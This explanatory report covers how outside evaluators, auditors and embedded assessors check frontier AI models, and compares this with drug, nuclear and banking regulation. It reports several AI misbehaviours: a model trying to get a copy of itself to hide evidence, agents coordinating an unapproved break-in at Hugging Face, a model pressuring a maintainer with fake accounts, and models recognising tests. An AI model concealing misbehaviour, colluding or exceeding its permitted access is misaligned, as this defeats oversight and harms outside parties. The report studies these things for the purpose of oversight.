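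METR concentrated on what Sol could do, because it thinks limited ability does more than good behaviour to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models. It also noticed cheating and concealment. The incidents OpenAI reported to it included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, since OpenAI would then probably catch worse behaviour too. METR might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether they have, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

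OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

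The report came out on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the model and gave a small group of partners access. OpenAI published the full system card on 9 July.

### What fits into ten working days

METR's agreement with Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5 was similar. METR was unpaid and had API access for 10 business days (METR, 2026). It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

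The summary appeared in the system card on 22 September, the day of release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an outside tester. In the card's opening pages, Anthropic states that the model is far from replacing its researchers and that external testing produced consistent findings. METR had called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The statements are compatible, but a reader who sees only the opening pages could think METR had confirmed more than it did.

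The UK AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they show a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks adapting the tests to the model and examining its successes and failures by hand. In the most thorough tier, which can take several weeks, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and the institute sometimes compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. METR's 10 business days would cover the first tier and perhaps part of the second.

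With so little time, an evaluator has to rely on the developer for much of its information. METR (2026) again had 10 business days for Claude Mythos 5.1, but drew mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident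 assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

### How many tests outsiders run

The cases so far involve two developers that invite outsiders fairly often. In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and developers funded some of the evaluators that tested their models. A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding, and the study found this concentration significantly greater than chance would produce.

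The researchers could see only what evaluators and funders disclosed, so they may have missed some payments and outside tests. Counting tests also gives a quick automated test the same weight as several weeks of work by specialists.

Not every outside test is meant as a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes three purposes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating tests or examining whether the results support its conclusions. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. Or they can supplement the developer's staff, for instance when it needs a virologist to design a test. In this role they are closer to contractors than to examiners, although a system card may still credit them as external testers.

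Readers often can't tell from a report how independent a test was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier models published between 2023 and 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, and scored how fully each covered nine topics, from 0 to 2 per topic. Reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information on selection and payment, while those by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored 0. The scores measure disclosure, so a well-run test could still get a 0. METR has since become more open, and its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both begin with a note on independence.

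### Agreements with the British and US governments

Government testing before release grew out of voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published results from joint tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

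The UK institute still receives some models early, but on terms that differ between companies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who work there, tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the team watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did.

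The US government had some influence on the release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. A request that the company agreed to, as OpenAI describes it, is a weaker check than a rule that makes release depend on a test result.

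Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could keep it without letting these outsiders decide whether a model is released.

When the UK's AI Security Institute set out its approach, it thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe, and it did not ask for the power to block releases. It expected to use tests to verify companies' claims, help developers improve their safeguards and keep the government informed. On this view, a good result means only that testers found no serious problem in the areas they covered. A regulator that wanted to make release depend on such tests would first have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

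### Which version to test

An evaluator that gets only the last checkpoint has little time to influence the model before release. Testing an earlier version allows more time, but the developer may change the model afterwards. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and the summary appeared almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this.

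The Frontier Model Forum favours testing a version close to the one customers will use, or one already in use, because faults in an unfinished model may disappear by themselves. This is reasonable for predicting what customers will encounter, but less helpful for risks inside the company, where staff may already have used the model for weeks. The AI Security Institute suggested testing at several points, such as when a model first overtakes the best existing ones, and again after release if the developer adds tools or makes other major changes. That would address both concerns, but would need much more time from evaluators and much more cooperation from the developer.

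### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model detects that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a company that doesn't exist or an unusually easy chance to misbehave. If a model behaves better when it detects these clues, the results will make it look safer than it is. This matters most for tests of conduct, though a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

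In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests of the model's conduct. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended studying this awareness more closely, along with bad reasoning that a model disguises. Three months later, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment too.

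Evaluators can study whether a model recognises tests by showing it both test scenarios and records of real use and seeing whether it can tell them apart. Souly and colleagues measured this ability separately from a model's tendency to bring up testing unprompted. Evaluators can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, if the developer lets them read it. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no remarks is only weak evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

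### Why developers limit access

Developers argue that using outside evaluators increases the risk that secrets will leak. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need, and protecting training data and weights in particular. A detailed description of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them, and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. Evaluators may also need expensive computing time, and few organisations have the skills to test frontier models well. For reasons like these, the forum wants each developer to choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

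Concern about competitors can also limit what outside testers publish. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

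METR accepts much of the case for secrecy. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence and to review reports for accidental disclosures. To protect secrets better, it also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

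The worry about security is still fair. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

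An evaluator with good security may still be barred from telling readers everything it learns. METR addressed this in the October assessment by having the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on the removed material. Readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside evaluators have worked without access to a developer's live internal systems. Without that access, evaluators can test how a model responds to them, but not how well the developer controls the copies its own staff use.

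### The UK institute's test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK institute ran a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real target. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The test almost certainly took place after the model's release. METR published its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June, and it published its summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on the same day as those models' system cards. The Mythos 5 evaluation tested how well the model could do difficult work, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model would deceive a stranger.

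Internet access made the UK institute's test more like real use, but it also exposed someone who had not agreed to take part. A sealed test environment offers more protection, but it may give the model more clues that the situation is artificial. It can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month. At the end of August, METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party.

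## Audits and evaluators placed inside companies

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the fault lay partly in the models and partly in how OpenAI monitored and contained them. Outsiders have to examine a company as well as its models to judge its precautions.

### What an audit examines

In an audit, outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's systems, practices and claims against a stated standard. If a company claims that its staff promptly review every alarm from the software that monitors its AI agents, testing the model can't confirm this. An auditor could sample past alarms, look up when someone opened each one, and ask the staff what they did about it.

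*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, is the most detailed proposal for such audits. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. These organisations could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

Under the proposal, auditors would look at four kinds of risk: people may misuse a model, for instance for hacking; the model may do harm by mistake or by pursuing the wrong goal; thieves may steal the model or its users' data; and harms may emerge as people use AI, such as addiction to it. For each kind, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

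The proposal warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about a whole system from examining one part. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests may pass every test, but if the company guards the weights badly, a thief could copy them and train the refusals away. Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. They would also cover the company's internal use of its models, because a model can do harm without being released.

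### How much an audit can establish

Audits differ in how much they rely on the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a finding deserves.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors at the lower levels depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. For example, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and METR might not have known if those scores had been wrong.

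At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. An outsider could then draw some conclusions about how well the company manages its models. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. To do so, they would need to know that the company had not kept a second set of records or an undisclosed model, and a company can hide those more easily than it can change a benchmark score. The proposal recommends research and trial audits to find out how these levels could work.

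Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days. The proposal would therefore have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would combine occasional deep examinations of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

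### Independence and payment

A company that can choose its auditor may look for a lenient one. To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait for a set period. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions.

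The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full one. Readers of the public version would have to trust the auditor's judgement about evidence they could not see. Under the proposal, a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies would supervise these auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

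Deciding who should pay auditors is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. It also asks AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work. It suggests that insurers and government departments could help encourage companies to accept audits, the departments by requiring audits of the AI they buy.

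### Evaluators with employee-like access

An audit needs information that companies do not normally release, and one way to get it is to work inside the company. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle first:

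| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can do, whether models behave as intended | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Internal systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
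| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after an event, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

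The paper focuses on internal use because developers increasingly rely on their best models for their own research, where a failure can come without warning. Continuous access would let evaluators follow a new problem as it develops and check later whether a fix worked. If a developer cannot offer this yet, the paper accepts repeated visits of flexible length as a temporary measure.

The paper recommends that the developer give evaluators anything else they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain to them. The evaluators would control the text of their reports. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a removal affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response saying which of the evaluators' recommendations it planned to adopt and how.

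If a serious concern remained unresolved, evaluators would take it to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues think particularly serious cases should go to a government body if everything else fails. Until then, everyone who receives the warning belongs to the company or to a body it set up.

### The pilot at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several that nobody had known about, according to Charnock and colleagues.

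This is good evidence that an outsider can find faults that a company's own staff missed. It does not show how good Anthropic's monitoring was overall, because one person examined only part of it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The other pilot followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack, which lasted several days, through a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

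Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done and why. They worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August, and the report came out on 26 August. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

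The investigators could study the agents' behavior in much more detail than outsiders normally can, but they arrived after the damage was done and had to reconstruct events from incomplete evidence. Charnock and colleagues argue that if a company agreed on access in advance, investigators could start sooner after an incident and would already know its systems. A standing team might also find a weakness before a model exploits it, as METR's employee did at Anthropic, though nobody knows whether a team at OpenAI would have found this one.

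### Why a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late

One of the models in the break-in was still being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A model can do serious harm during internal use, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, as METR also warned.

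Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run as well as the model it produces. Its proposed "training-run assessment" would cover checkpoints from different stages, records of the model's attempts at tasks, the rewards that shaped its behaviour, and the developer's response to warning signs. If a model began to conceal misbehaviour halfway through training, the final checkpoint might show no trace of the change, but evaluators could look through the run for when it began and what had rewarded it. Apollo plans to sell or provide such assessments, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the order of events in the Hugging Face case supports it.

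### The promises of September 2026

Amid public alarm about the break-in, the heads of the largest AI companies began to support embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to them in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whether or not its competitors did so. Sam Altman then promised, on 12 September, that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

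The promises left most of the details open. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
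- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

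The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini of the Gender Shades audit. Some run organisations that would carry out the evaluations. The signatories describe embedded evaluation as an addition to wider openness, and also want companies to give other independent researchers more access.

### Access and evidence

Evaluators with employee-like access may still produce weak findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators had more records than they could read and depended on unreliable AI agents to go through them. Evaluators can also spend months inside a company without answering a question that matters to outsiders.

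Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests by embedded evaluators are especially hard to repeat, because outsiders who doubt a result lack the access needed to run the test again.

Apollo's answer is to start from specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

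1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests give no sign that the model is inclined to it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

A single clear attempt would disprove the third claim, but a search that finds none proves little unless the searchers would have recognised an attempt. The weight an unsuccessful search deserves therefore depends on the fourth claim, which evaluators could test by checking whether monitors notice examples of bad reasoning.

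This method gives readers something specific to assess, and the developer cannot pass just by letting evaluators in. But evaluators who examine only a fixed list of claims may miss problems nobody anticipated, and Charnock and colleagues value embedded assessments partly because evaluators can follow up surprises. A good arrangement would need time to check the listed claims and to investigate unexpected findings. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

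### Anthropic's evaluators

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there was still no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

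Accenture's independence is open to question because it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, a harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales. Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the open letter's request. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions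 in narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the published version omitted most of the key evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, which was much broader than the categories in its October announcement. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

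METR's access did not settle the question either. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

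Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess the four claims about subversion and publish two reports. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's own tests missed. It can sample from checkpoints saved during the run, and has provisionally agreed to examine OpenAI's monitoring again.

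Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, planned to start in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's staff can read the chain of thought of several models, including at least one for internal use only, and OpenAI decides whether they may see more. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

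Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in one, it could tell the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. This is the agreement's most important restriction for checks before release, because Transluce would know about a problem while there was still time to act, but only OpenAI and the committee could respond to it.

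Under its terms, Apollo may publish what an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

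Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out questions that evaluators have failed to ask. When someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

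OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI both intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Trade secrets, legal risk and cost

One reason for these limits is that evaluators who work in a company's office may see or overhear secrets unrelated to their task, such as a new training method. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet and supervise evaluators, keep them away from other work and limit what they can take out of the building. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards.

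Working on site is safer for some material. A company that lets evaluators use a sensitive model on its own machines does not have to open a connection to outside machines, and the attacks on METR's systems in 2026 showed that evaluators can be targets too. But an employee who knows that a company minder is present, or that OpenAI will hear about the conversation, may leave out what an evaluator needs to know. Limits on what evaluators can copy or carry away would protect many secrets without discouraging employees from speaking openly.

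Companies may also fear that evaluators will find evidence of wrongdoing, which could damage a company's reputation or help someone sue it. A court might also order an evaluator to hand over notes. Charnock and colleagues think clear rules on publication, redaction and court orders can manage part of this risk. Such rules cannot remove it, and a rule that did would protect the company from the scrutiny it had invited. The case for letting a company correct factual errors before publication is much stronger than the case for letting it avoid embarrassment.

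The remaining objection is that staff have to take time from other work to answer questions, arrange access and review drafts. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce this work. The pilots so far have been small, with one person at Anthropic in March and three at OpenAI in the summer. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion, so it can probably afford much more.

Skilled evaluators are probably harder to find than funding. METR took part in both pilots, now has agreements with both companies, and still tests new models before release. One of the most urgent problems listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* is how to expand the field quickly without losing quality. A company that wants to admit several strong, independent teams at once, as requested in the open letter, may have trouble finding them.

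## Legal duties to admit outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators into their offices, and either company could later stop doing so. By contrast, a company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, approves it. Companies do most of the late-stage work on new drugs, as they do on frontier models, yet drugs still get an independent check before sale. This suggests that company-led research does not by itself remove such checks.

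### How drug approval works

Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to block the trial, and an ethics committee must approve it. The company then usually runs trials in three stages. The first stage mainly tests safety and dose in a small number of people. The second tests for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Doctors at hospitals and universities treat the patients, but the company pays for the trials, usually designs them and holds the data.

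When the company applies for approval, it gives the FDA results for individual patients as well as averages, so the agency's own doctors and statisticians can redo the calculations. Inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials and the factories that will make the drug. The FDA sometimes asks a panel of outside specialists for advice but makes the decision itself. A standard review of a new drug takes about ten months after the FDA accepts the application. If the evidence is too weak, the FDA refuses approval, and the company has to supply more evidence or give up.

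The company therefore does nearly all the testing, much as an AI developer does, but the check is independent because people outside the company see the raw data and can refuse approval. A university that wanted to sell a drug would need the same approval. Because the law requires this check, research can move into companies without removing it. AI had no such law when universities built the leading models, so the move to companies could not have removed a legally required check.

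The best-known refusal concerned thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Under the law at the time, the application would take effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. But the company had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called trials, and some American babies were born with the same defects. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules on trials and began to require the FDA's explicit approval and evidence that a drug works.

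FDA review does not catch every danger. The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the drug's maker withdrew it five years later after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Company fees also pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs. Companies owe the fees whether or not the FDA approves their drugs, which weakens the incentive to be lenient, but critics still worry that the agency is too close to the companies.

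### Inspectors on site

Other industries have to admit inspectors continuously. Charnock and colleagues cite US rules on nuclear power and banking as precedents for embedded assessments of AI companies. The nuclear rule requires a power plant to give government inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The banking law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath.

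The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down, and bank regulators can restrict a bank's business. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access but no comparable authority behind it. Regulators do not always use their authority, however. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

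### Where the comparison fails

A cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after two years, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a general-purpose AI model is safe. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much with the treatment of cheating that a regulator with a 24-hour limit on time horizons could have justified either allowing or blocking its release. People also use one model for thousands of purposes, some of them hostile, whereas the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and doses. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

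A drug also stays the same after approval, and its maker needs the FDA's permission for major changes to how it is made, whereas AI developers can change a released model whenever they like. For example, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively agreeable almost a year after the model's release. A ten-month review would also be far too slow for companies that release several models a year.

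These differences make approval harder to design, but an agreed measure may still emerge. Controlled drug trials were far from routine in 1938, when Congress first required evidence of safety, and they became standard partly because the 1962 law required them. A law requiring evidence about AI models could similarly push developers and regulators to work out better tests, though it might work poorly until they did.

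### AI rules now in force or on the way

The existing AI rules are much weaker than drug law:

| Rule | Status and dates | Must outsiders evaluate a model before release? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act, which regulators can enforce for new models since August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027 | Normally yes, with two exceptions | No approval needed, but the European Commission can order a model off the market under the Act |
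| Illinois SB 315 | Law from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | No, the audit is annual | Nobody, under this law |
| California SB 53 | Law since 1 January 2026 | No | Nobody, under this law |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | No | Nobody, under this law |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed on 2 June 2026, voluntary for developers | Only if the developer agrees | Nobody, under this order |

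The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, details how to do this. Its chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused in July 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives the timetable for enforcement.

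The final chapter on safety, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Decoder reported that the first draft had asked for enough independent testing "before deployment" by the EU's AI Office and others. The final version still suggests external evaluation before release, because signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model by then, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the report's contents. But signatories do not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

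*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two cases in which a signatory can skip the outside evaluation. The first is when the signatory can show, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. This spares evaluators from repeating their work on every small update, but a model can match its predecessor on standard tests and still behave worse, as the GPT-4o update did. The second is when the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator, which may happen often because so few organisations can test frontier models.

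Of these rules, the Code comes closest to requiring an independent check before release, but the developer still appoints the evaluators and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, it can examine the model itself, and the Commission can fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Withdrawal would do little about a model whose weights were already public.

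### Three American states

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits when it enacted Senate Bill (SB) 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

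Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. According to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page, the framework must cover outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, and the developer must publish a report before deploying a new or substantially changed frontier model. The auditor checks each year whether the company has complied. Developers must also publish the audit reports, with redactions, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

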